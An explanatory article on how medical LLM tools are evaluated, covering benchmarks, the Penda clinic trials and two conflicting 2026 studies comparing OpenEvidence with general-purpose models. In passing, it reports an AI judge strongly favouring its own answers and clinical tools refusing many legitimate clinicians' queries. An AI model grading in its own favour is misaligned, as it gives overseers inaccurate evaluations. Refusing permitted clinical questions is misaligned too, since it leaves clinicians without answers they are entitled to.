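# Evaluating medical AI tools built on large language models: base models, whole workflows and model replacement

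## The parts of a medical AI tool and the comparisons that can be made

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Companies, hospitals and clinic chains build LLMs into clinical products that check clinicians' notes for errors, answer questions about treatment, summarise records or draft letters. The base model is the general LLM inside such a product, as the LLM's developer supplies it. The configuration is everything else: prompts, settings, the documents the tool searches, the surrounding software and the rules for human review. Together, the base model and the configuration make up a medical LLM tool.

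Public rankings of base models, though easy to find, are not enough to establish how well a tool built on the top-ranked model will work in a clinic. Knowing what each part of a tool does, and exactly which two things a study compared, helps explain why.

### From a typed prescription to a changed one

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year in practice, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks patient records during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and includes an example in which a clinician prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic and removed it after a warning.

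The clinician in that visit did not have to ask the tool anything, because the record system sends it the documentation so far whenever a user finishes typing in one of the important fields (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis, medications) and moves on. Other tools run only when the user types a question. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a tool of this kind inside the health records of an academic medical center. It receives the user's query along with the patient's record.

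The next part is the system prompt, text that the tool's makers wrote in advance and that the tool sends to the model with every call. Penda's prompt contains facts about its clinics, a summary of the relevant practice guidelines, a description of the task, and worked examples of mild and serious problems. It also contains instructions to return a color for severity, a reason, and an action to consider.

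Penda puts its guidelines directly into the prompt. Many tools instead search a knowledge base, which is a collection of guidelines, papers or patient records, and add the passages they find to the question before sending it to the model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The hip-disease tool in *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment* searches by meaning to find related passages and by exact wording to find precise staging terms. It also divides the work into diagnosis, staging, treatment and further examinations. Software that splits a task into several model calls and combines the results is called orchestration.

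The base model runs only at this point. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomized trial of a version of AI Consult that used the May 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's temperature was 0.1, a low setting that makes answers vary little from run to run, and its replies were limited to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed. Models that reason at length before answering do better on hard health questions, but Penda found that clinicians acted on advice only if it arrived quickly.

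A medical AI tool may have guardrails, which check the model's output before the user sees it. The University of Pennsylvania lists them among the components that almost always surround a medical LLM, along with the prompt template, the retrieval step and the human in the loop. A guardrail can also act before the model answers. Unell and colleagues trained a small statistical model to estimate, from the query and its context, whether the user would reject the reply, so that the hospital could add a check or withhold the answer.

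The next part is the display. AI Consult shows a green checkmark for no concerns, a yellow bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In the antibiotic case, the flag was red. The last part is the clinician's decision. After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the plan or leave it as it was. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the trial, and clinicians had followed the advice in full in 195 of them.

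### Commercial and open-weight base models

The base model that the tool calls can be commercial or open-weight. The developer of a commercial model keeps its weights (the numbers produced by training) private and sells access to the model as a service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on their own machines. People often loosely call these models open-source, even though their training data and code may be private.

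Researchers run commercial and open-weight models differently when testing them. For *Medmarks*, a large set of medical tests, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) sent questions to the commercial models over the internet and ran the open-weight ones on their own server with up to eight high-end graphics processors. Hospitals can use commercial models without passing patient data through a public service. The hospital system that Unell and colleagues studied reaches its two language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, under an arrangement that meets the rules for protected health information.

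*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a study of an open-weight model can state exactly which model it tested. A vendor may update a commercial model continuously without disclosing its weights or, sometimes, a precise version. A measurement made in March may therefore describe a model that the service no longer supplies in June.

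### MedQA, HealthBench and MedHELM

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from medical board examinations and mock tests. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents 12,723 questions in English, each with four options, and uses 1,273 of them as the test set. A typical question describes a 27-year-old man with painful urination, unprotected sex on a recent trip, white cells in the urine and a negative culture, and asks for the most likely cause (*Chlamydia trachomatis*). The question supplies the history, the test results and four possible causes, so answering it doesn't require taking a history, ordering tests or narrowing down the causes to those four.

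MedQA originally tested systems with a knowledge base. Jin and colleagues supplied 18 textbooks, and two physicians judged that these held enough evidence to answer 88 of 100 sampled English questions. The best combination of search and reading programs at the time got 36.7% right on the test. Researchers now mostly give the questions to a model alone, and the top scores are around 99%, according to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026). One percentage point on the test set is about 13 questions, so the difference between two models with scores this high can be only a few questions.

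OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it consists of 5,000 health dialogues and that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote the criteria for scoring replies, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) applies them. The survey stresses that performance falls by a third in the worst case, a drop that average scores hide.

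Papers disagree about HealthBench's format. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, call it multi-turn, while *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* calls it single-turn. Both descriptions are partly right, because a dialogue can contain several earlier turns, but the model under test writes only the final reply, and nobody answers it. The MedHELM team also objects that exhaustive, cautious replies score best, which suits a public advice line better than an assistant to a busy clinician.

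MedHELM itself is a good example of a model ranking. It covers 121 medical tasks, from diagnosis to billing codes, with 37 benchmarks, and its headline number is the win rate: the share of head-to-head comparisons with the other models that a model wins. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini led the nine models with 66%. GPT-4o won 58% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 won 30%. Those last two look far apart, yet their average scores were 0.74 and 0.70. A win rate keeps the order of two models on each benchmark and throws away the distance between them, and it also depends on which other models are in the pool. (All nine date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of historical interest. The method is still current.)

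Even a "bare" model score depends on some configuration. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) explains that turning a dataset into a MedHELM test means choosing the text the model reads, an instruction, a reference answer and a scoring rule. In one example, the text is a patient note, the instruction asks for the patient's bleeding-risk score, the reference answer is "4", and only an exact match counts. In that early round of testing, some models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, often lost points because they declined sensitive questions or wrote an explanation where the scoring rule required a letter. Warner and colleagues had the same problem and wrote a more tolerant grading function so that correct answers in the wrong format would count.

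### Four comparisons

S(m,c) is the score of base model m in configuration c, and "bare" is the minimal configuration of a benchmark. Most published evidence about medical LLM tools comes from one of four comparisons.

| Comparison | What someone measures | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Model against model | S(A,bare) − S(B,bare) | Which base model does better on fixed questions with almost nothing around it? |
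| Finished tool against bare model | S(A,c) − S(B,bare) | Does the product do better than a general-purpose model on its own? |
| Tool with and without one part | S(A,c) − S(A,c without the part) | What does this part add or take away, given this model and the rest of the tool? |
| Care with and without the tool | Decisions, errors or patient outcomes of clinicians who have the tool, minus those of clinicians who do not | Does care change? |

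MedHELM and *Medmarks* compare models with one another, and they do it well. MedHELM states that its design isolates differences between models and leaves work with human experts and the effect of retrieval to later studies.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) counts among its high-stakes questions whether doctors need a specialized product or would do as well with a general-purpose model. Tests of OpenEvidence, a search-and-answer product for clinicians, address this question. Developers of general-purpose models now sell to the same users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians together with a new benchmark for clinical tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A finished tool and a bare model usually differ in two ways at once, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. If a product built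 on model A beats model B alone, the advantage could come from the product's base model, its configuration or both.

An ablation avoids that by removing or replacing one part and keeping everything else fixed. Clean ablations are hard to get from products in use. The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In the second version, Penda made the tool run automatically and also introduced the three-color display, so a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of the two changes. An ablation result also may not hold if the model in the tool is replaced. Removing the knowledge base might lower model A's score by five points but have no effect on model B's.

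Unlike these three comparisons, comparing care with and without the tool involves patients. Penda's clinics provide two examples of this, with the same base model and nearly the same tool. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits, with half of the clinicians at each clinic assigned access to the tool, AI Consult. Physicians who did not know which visits had involved the tool rated a sample of 5,666. They found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than those without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

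The later randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and measured their outcomes as well as what clinicians recorded. Clinicians with the tool had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan, but treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in the tool's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes no effect. Failures were rarer than the planners had expected, so the trial could rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

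Individual visits can look much more dramatic. Njeri, a clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who "would have just gone home" without the tool's warning, and whose diagnosis a specialist then confirmed. Such a case is a good reason to run a trial, but it can't replace the trial's result, because people tend to forget the visits in which a warning changed nothing.

### Model-level and workflow-level evaluation

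Patil and colleagues, who work in neurosurgery and medical physics, make the most important distinction here, between model-level and workflow-level evaluation. Model-level evaluation scores a model's outputs offline against a fixed set of questions. It can show that the outputs are plausible, but not whether care gets better or worse once clinicians and patients act on them. Workflow-level evaluation compares clinicians working with the model against usual care, prospectively and, if possible, with random assignment. It measures downstream outcomes: diagnostic and management decisions, time to escalation, quality of documentation, patients' understanding, differences between groups of patients, and adverse events. It also includes monitoring after launch. Patil and colleagues would require evidence from both levels before giving a system more autonomy, and would use benchmark scores as a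 coarse first screen at most.

The paper is an opinion piece, but it cites randomized trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources. In another, it did improve their management decisions. The paper also makes the reverse point, which rankings tend to obscure, that a modest model can be useful in a tightly bounded job, such as drafting an inbox reply that a clinician edits.

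The American Medical Informatics Association divides evaluation slightly differently. *From Innovation to Impact* reports that it recommends assessing technical performance, health impact, and usability and workflow. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) criticizes many claims of physician-level performance for relying on narrow tests that don't reproduce the incomplete information of everyday care. Korom and colleagues go furthest, arguing that the main bottleneck is now a "model-implementation gap" rather than the need for better models. This view comes from a clinic operator and a model developer, which both have an interest in it. They still list a capable model as one of three conditions for success, along with a design that fits the clinic and active work to get clinicians to use it.

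Some studies fall between the two levels. When researchers test a finished product on a fixed set of questions, the whole tool produces the answers, but no clinician acts on them. Such a study gives more information about the product than a model ranking does, but it cannot show an effect on care.

In the Penda trial, AI Consult improved treatment plans but did not measurably reduce treatment failures. No one could have predicted either result from GPT-4o's 58% win rate on MedHELM. Agweyu and colleagues limit the trial's findings to the specific model version and the kind of patients studied.

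### Why the better model can make the worse tool

Suppose that a clinic network has settled on a configuration c and must choose between base models A and B. A vendor's ranking supplies this difference:

S(A,bare) − S(B,bare)

The buyer needs another one:

S(A,c) − S(B,c)

To relate them, let d(A) = S(A,c) − S(A,bare) be the number of points that the configuration adds to model A, or takes away if negative, and define d(B) in the same way. Then:

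S(A,c) − S(B,c) = [S(A,bare) − S(B,bare)] + [d(A) − d(B)]

The last bracket is the interaction, which is the difference between the configuration's effect on one model and its effect on the other. The vendor's difference equals the buyer's difference only if the interaction is zero, that is, if the configuration changes both models' performance by the same amount.

In an invented example, model A scores 90 and model B scores 86 when tested bare. The configuration lowers A's score by 3 points, perhaps because its makers wrote the prompt to suit another model, and raises B's by 4, perhaps because the knowledge base fills gaps that A did not have. The interaction is −3 − 4 = −7, which turns A's 4-point lead into a 3-point deficit. B therefore leads in the tool by 90 to 87, even though every number in the vendor's ranking was correct.

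A smaller interaction can also matter. If the configuration had added 1 point to A's score and 4 to B's, A would still lead, but only by 91 to 90, and a buyer might reasonably choose on price or speed. The order reverses only when the interaction works against the leader and exceeds its margin. A ranking is therefore most reliable when the gap between two models is wide, for instance between a very small model and one of the best, and least reliable among close rivals, which a buyer is most likely to be comparing. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were 4 points apart in MedHELM's average scores, the same margin as in the invented example.

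The size of real interactions between model and configuration has to be measured and cannot be read from a table of bare-model scores, but there are reasons not to assume it is zero. Even among nearly bare models, the ranking depends on the task. In *Medmarks*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on questions with checkable answers but eighth of twelve on open-ended ones, behind two versions of the open-weight medical model Baichuan. A change of task is not a change of configuration, but this result shows how easily the top of a ranking can change. In the hospital system that Unell and colleagues studied, knowing the user's profession, the department and which of the two models would reply made rejections easier to predict than knowing the query alone. This evidence is limited because users had rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions with the system, and the analysis did not separate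 the effect of the model from that of the other factors. A systematic review, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, also concludes that performance depends less on any single technique than on how developers combine them.

The boundary between yellow and red is an obvious place where an interaction could arise in AI Consult. Penda designed the tool so that any general model can replace GPT-4o, and the swap is technically easy. But Penda set this boundary mainly through explanations and examples in the prompt, and adjusted it in live testing until clinicians stopped getting too many alerts. A different model given the same prompt could draw the boundary elsewhere. It might outscore GPT-4o on every benchmark and still interrupt clinicians so often that they begin to ignore it.

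Measuring the interaction between model and tool requires four scores, one for each model on its own and one for each model in the tool. Only the two scores in the tool, S(A,c) and S(B,c), are needed to choose between A and B, and the vendor's ranking includes neither.

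## Testing finished products against general-purpose models

In June 2026, two research groups each compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One group found it gave worse answers than all three models, and the other found it gave better ones. Both groups used real questions from clinicians and hid each system's name from the people who rated the answers. The disagreement matters because 1.12 million licensed US clinicians were using OpenEvidence by September, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

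### The NYU Langone study

The first group works at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. UpToDate Expert AI is the AI assistant of a long-established clinical reference work. During peer review, the team replaced the three general-purpose models with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Nature Medicine* published the revised article on June 12, 2026, as *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. The journal also released a *Peer Review File* containing the reviewers' reports and the team's replies, which show how much the study changed during review.

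The team ran three tests. The first used 500 questions from MedQA and the second used 500 from HealthBench. All three general-purpose models scored higher than both clinical tools on both tests, and GPT-5.2 had the highest HealthBench score. The third test used 100 de-identified queries that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. The team gave these queries to the same five systems and to Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears automatically above search results.

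Twelve clinicians scored the answers to the 100 queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three of them rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 ratings. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude 3.52. Google's AI Overview averaged 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. Every statistically significant difference was between one of the top three and one of the bottom three, and each of the 12 clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools.

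OpenEvidence therefore trailed the three models by 0.28 to 0.38 points. Part of that gap came from presentation, because its clarity score of 2.84 was the lowest of the six systems. (If the overall score is a plain mean of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three.) The paper concludes that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication and not knowledge, but the error table in the *Peer Review File* suggests that this may be slightly too simple. The table sorts the notes that raters left beside low scores. OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganized answers, but it also had 12 of the 33 complaints about missing safety-critical information, more than any other system. The notes were optional and the categories were created afterwards, so this is weak evidence either way.

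UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, while Google's AI Overview refused 6% and the other systems 1% to 3%. The six systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or in hallucinations (invented facts or sources), but 100 queries are too few to reliably detect a difference between, for example, harm in 3% of answers and harm in 9%.

The raters often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.10 and 0.20. Most disagreements were by only one point, though, and averages over hundreds of ratings vary much less than single ratings.

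### What the peer reviewers changed

The first submission used only MedQA and HealthBench. One reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had written HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only grader, and that an OpenAI model was among the top scorers. The reviewer also objected that both benchmarks are public, so the newest models might have seen the questions in training. In response, the revised paper added the 100 private queries and replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models. It also dropped every analysis that pooled two clinical tools against three general-purpose models.

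The three new graders, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the systems being compared. The reviewer pointed this out, and the researchers agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as their primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. That seems right, and it means the case against OpenEvidence rests mainly on 100 queries from one hospital system.

The test dates are another reason to discount the two benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench. According to the *Peer Review File*, the clinical tools' answers dated from September to November 2025, while the team queried the general-purpose models in February 2026. The team switched to newer general-purpose models during review but kept the clinical tools' old answers, which gave the general-purpose models several extra months of development. For the 100 real queries, the team collected new answers from the clinical tools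 in February.

### A survey of 149 physicians

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence between June 7 and June 14, 2026. It excluded follow-up questions and requests for translation, documentation or summaries. A language model then reworded each question slightly to remove identifying details. The 620 questions that received at least one rating form a public benchmark called Real-POCQi, short for Real-world Point-Of-Care Queries. Examples include whether oral fluconazole is contraindicated in pregnancy and what size separates a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass.

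The team put the questions to OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The 149 physicians worked in 36 states and saw only questions from their own specialties. For each question, a physician read answers from two of the four systems side by side, in identical formatting. The physician then marked a preference on each of five dimensions, using a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

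The main measure is the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage that it lost, averaged over its three rivals. A tie counts for neither side. Two-thirds of the physicians saw the text without citations, and their ratings produced the primary results:

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
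| Accuracy | 24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | 3.5 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | 0.5 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | 3.1 |

A win difference of 25 points on accuracy means that physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy 25 percentage points more often than the other model's, not that OpenEvidence was right that much more often. Against GPT-5.5, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5's in 14.7%, so about 40% were ties. Many of the wins were slight. When only "much better" ratings were counted, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy fell to 9.6 points, which was still significant.

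Answer length could instead explain these results. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy and completeness when its answer was longer. But OpenEvidence still had a positive win difference on accuracy (17.2 points) when its answer was shorter, while Claude and Gemini each had a negative win difference of more than 20 points when theirs were.

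The source-quality result, the largest number in the table, needs more caution. The physicians who produced it could not see the citations, so they could judge sources only by the guidelines or journals an answer mentioned in its text. Raters also agreed on verifiability hardly more than chance would predict. Among physicians who did see citations, OpenEvidence's lead was much larger, and its win difference on verifiability rose to 59.7 points. That could reflect better references, but some raters could also have recognized OpenEvidence by its citation style. Feng and colleagues had made the version without citations their primary analysis for this reason.

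### OpenEvidence's part in the survey

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. The company also helped write the data collection plan, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the respondents. None of the authors is affiliated with the company. Feng analyzed the results without knowing which system was which, following a plan the team had fixed in advance.

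Palmer reported in STAT News (*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, 2026) that OpenEvidence approached the study's researchers three days after the NYU article appeared, and that the researchers posted their results less than two weeks later.

The raters did not know which system had written each answer, so the 1.2% completion rate is less of a problem here than in a survey of physicians' opinions of OpenEvidence, where it would invalidate the results. Physicians who reply to an email from OpenEvidence may still favor its answers because they are used to its style and like it. About half of the raters had an account, and their ratings gave OpenEvidence a win difference on accuracy of 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among those without one. Familiarity may have added to the lead, but it does not explain all of it.

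### Language models as judges of the same answers

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but did badly on the order of the rest. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over the five dimensions, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favored its own answers. Combining the three judges did not help (−0.067). These figures are rough because, with only four systems, swapping two adjacent ones in a ranking changes tau by about 0.33.

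*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* found no systematic pattern of self-preference in GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on four other clinical tasks. But a panel of competing models produced the NYU team's HealthBench scores, and a similar panel ranked the runners-up in Feng's study no better than chance.

### Why the two rankings disagree

The studies differ in nearly every design choice:

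| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real queries | 100 queries to NYU Langone's private GPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 clinicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Scale | Each answer alone, 1 to 4, four dimensions | Two answers side by side, five-step preference, five dimensions |
| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand, in a browser | Through its API |
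| Access to general-purpose models | API, with search switched on | API, with search switched on |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence version | September 2025 for the benchmarks, February 2026 for the queries | June 2026 |
| Real queries public | Only a sample | Yes |

(An API is a connection through which a program, instead of a person at a screen, sends questions and receives answers.)

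The first row is the most suspicious because each study took its real queries from the users of one kind of system, and that kind of system won. Clinicians learn what a tool does well and bring it suitable questions, so a sample of any tool's traffic probably favors that tool. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this. Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, told Palmer that the NYU queries were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. But length may not be the key difference, since all 20 questions in the random sample that Feng and colleagues printed are a single sentence or less.

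Both teams used HealthBench, which allows a partial check. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence's users. The physicians still preferred OpenEvidence on all five dimensions, though by smaller margins (14.1 points on accuracy). In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored lower on HealthBench than every general-purpose model. The origin of the questions therefore cannot fully explain the different results. The NYU team scored answers against HealthBench's fixed criteria, while the physicians chose the answer they preferred, and the NYU team's OpenEvidence answers were about nine months older. Either difference, or both together, could have reversed the ranking.

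The general-purpose models are a less likely cause. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are newer than the versions NYU tested, so they should have been harder for OpenEvidence to beat. Both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had the highest average on the NYU queries, but in Feng's survey more physicians preferred OpenEvidence to Gemini for accuracy than the reverse. Perhaps OpenEvidence improved between February and June, but nobody outside the company can check because its API had no version number.

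Specialty matching could affect the results in either direction. A cardiologist is well placed to spot an error in an answer about heart failure, but may not be the typical reader of that answer. A French-language article, *OpenEvidence* (2026), summarizes a *JAMA* study of 271 million questions put to the product. Three of the study's authors work for the company. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of physicians' questions fell outside their own field. Physicians reading outside their field might care more about clarity, on which OpenEvidence came last at NYU. The *JAMA* study also found that 33.1% of questions concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis, a different mix from that of most examination-style tests.

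Access and prompting also affect the results. One reviewer objected that a browser can add hidden instructions or cut an answer short. The NYU team agreed but said the clinical tools had no public API. The reviewer then suggested matching the length or format of answers across systems. The team declined because clinicians see the format along with the content, and a confusing layout is a defect. That is a good argument if the study is meant to evaluate the product.

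Feng and colleagues gave the general-purpose models each question directly, with little clinical instruction, and they warn that better prompts might have raised those models' scores. They used APIs with fixed settings, and an API call does not include the instructions that a consumer app adds. The test therefore does not quite compare the systems as a clinician would meet them in a general user interface, which is how they describe it. A hospital that wrote a careful prompt for GPT-5.5 would have a third kind of system, which neither study tested.

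### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence responded to the NYU article with a letter to *Nature Medicine* calling for a retraction and a public apology, Spichak reported in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026). Its scientific objections overlap with those of the reviewers. The company argued on LinkedIn that other models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers, and that HealthBench rewards style. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, quotes its example of an answer that scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. The company also said that the authors had added the real queries only after reviewers criticized the first version.

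The objection about contamination is fair for MedQA and HealthBench, but not for the 100 private queries. It was also reasonable to add those queries late, since reviewers had asked for a better test. OpenEvidence has a stronger complaint about how the NYU team selected the queries, and UpToDate similarly called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The team published its scoring rubric and some sample questions, but nobody else can rerun the test or check the selection for bias. Real-POCQi is public, so the study with the company's involvement is more open in this respect.

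OpenEvidence's position on benchmarks has varied somewhat with its results. In the summer of 2025, as Kucharski notes, the company announced that it had built the first AI to score 100% on the US medical licensing examination. Its founder and CEO, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer in July 2026 that researchers who wanted API access should not use multiple-choice benchmarks. Two months later, the company was advertising a perfect score on MedQA.

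OpenEvidence's most serious allegation is that the NYU researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company says they asked for its API to power a competing in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stands by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests under institutional and journal policies, but declined to comment further. Outsiders cannot establish what happened because the request and refusal were private.

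Even if the account is accurate, it would not show that the ratings are wrong, because the 12 clinicians did not know which answers came from OpenEvidence. A conflict of interest could still have influenced the choice of queries, which is another reason to publish them. The same reasoning applies to the other study, in which the raters were also blinded but OpenEvidence paid them and supplied the questions.

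### What nobody knows about the base models

Suppose that all these problems disappeared and both teams agreed that OpenEvidence trails GPT-5.5 by 4 points on some test. A buyer or an engineer would still want to know why. In the earlier notation, the product scores S(A,c). Both teams ran the general-purpose model B in a simple setup with web search, s, so the difference splits into two parts:

S(A,c) − S(B,s) = [S(A,c) − S(A,s)] + [S(A,s) − S(B,s)]

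The first bracket is what the product's configuration adds to its own base model, compared with plain web search. The second is the difference between the two base models when both use plain web search. A test of the finished product could show a deficit of 4 points because the configuration adds 6 points to a base model that is 10 points weaker. It would show the same deficit if the base models were equally good and the configuration lowered the score by 4 points, which can happen when a search of the medical literature fetches the wrong passages. The company should replace only the base model with a better one in the first case, and repair only the configuration in the second.

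Separating the bracketed terms requires a score for the base model, A, outside the product, but OpenEvidence has not disclosed what A is. In a January 2026 press release, OpenEvidence described a "conductor" that sends each question to one of several proprietary models, each specialized in a branch of medicine, and said it trained its system only on medical journals and medical data. The press release does not name a base model. According to the NYU study, it is hard to establish why the clinical tools did worse because their architecture is unknown.

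Other companies' products show that disclosure is possible. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) evaluates Doctorina, a product that questions a patient and recommends next steps, and lists the models in its source code. OpenAI's o3 acts as the doctor, GPT-5 writes the final recommendations and reads attachments, GPT-5 mini handles translation and follow-up, and o3-mini finds references. A researcher with that list could give the same cases to o3 alone and see what the rest of the product contributes. The list also shows that a "specialized clinical tool" may consist entirely of general-purpose models.

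### Scale against specialization

Many readers took the NYU result as proof that large general models beat small specialized ones. *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the result unsurprising and said the general point is a big reason why Emergent Ventures, a grant program, quickly rejects many proposals. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who had no part in the study, told Spichak that general models often overtake smaller specialized ones once they are large enough to take in data from specialist fields. OpenEvidence was built on the opposite assumption. *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, presents training smaller, specialized models as the insight of Nadler's team.

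The NYU researchers softened their position somewhat during review, removing a sentence that suggested the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models might become artificial. The revised version, as quoted in the *Peer Review File*, proposes that scale, alignment and reasoning across fields "may outweigh domain-specific tuning" for particular tasks. The researchers also proposed adding that their result reflects one point in time and that specialization could become more valuable if the returns to scale diminish.

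Even the softer version of the claim goes beyond the data. Testing whether scale beats specialization would require varying a model's size and its medical training separately while holding the rest of the product constant. Neither team could do this because the makers of all these systems keep the sizes of their models private. "Specialization" can also mean training on medical text, searching a medical library, or formatting answers for a busy doctor. OpenEvidence's low clarity score concerns formatting, and a larger base model would not necessarily improve it.

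The scores of Google's two entries in the NYU study are also hard to explain by scale alone. On the real queries, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.62 and Google's AI Overview averaged 3.27, a gap of 0.35 points, close to the 0.38 between Gemini and OpenEvidence. Google's access to large models did not guarantee a good score for its search feature, which did about as badly as the clinical tools. The overview may run on a smaller model because it has to be quick and free, or its format may have lowered its score.

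Feng and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, that targeted engineering and customization can produce real gains. They could be right, but their study doesn't isolate the effect of engineering, just as the NYU study doesn't isolate the effect of scale. OpenEvidence might have won with a mediocre configuration if its undisclosed base models were excellent.

Other evidence favors the clinical tools on at least one outcome. ARISE, a research network with members at Stanford, built a benchmark called NOHARM from real requests to specialists, with a harm rating for each plausible recommendation. In results from July 2026 that Palmer describes, four clinical products, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. Most of the errors left out something important. The differences among the four clinical products were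 not significant, although Doximity, which makes one of them, advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence.

NOHARM counts against any general rule that scale wins, but it cannot separate the products' base models from their configurations either.

### Newer versions since June

The systems in both studies are out of date. In September 2026, OpenEvidence replaced its default model with Osler, which answers in under five seconds. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* describes two slower options that search more, Sackett, which takes about 30 seconds, and Snow, which takes about five minutes. Anyone testing OpenEvidence now has to specify which of the three they used, and the three models' scores may differ from one another as much as from a competitor's.

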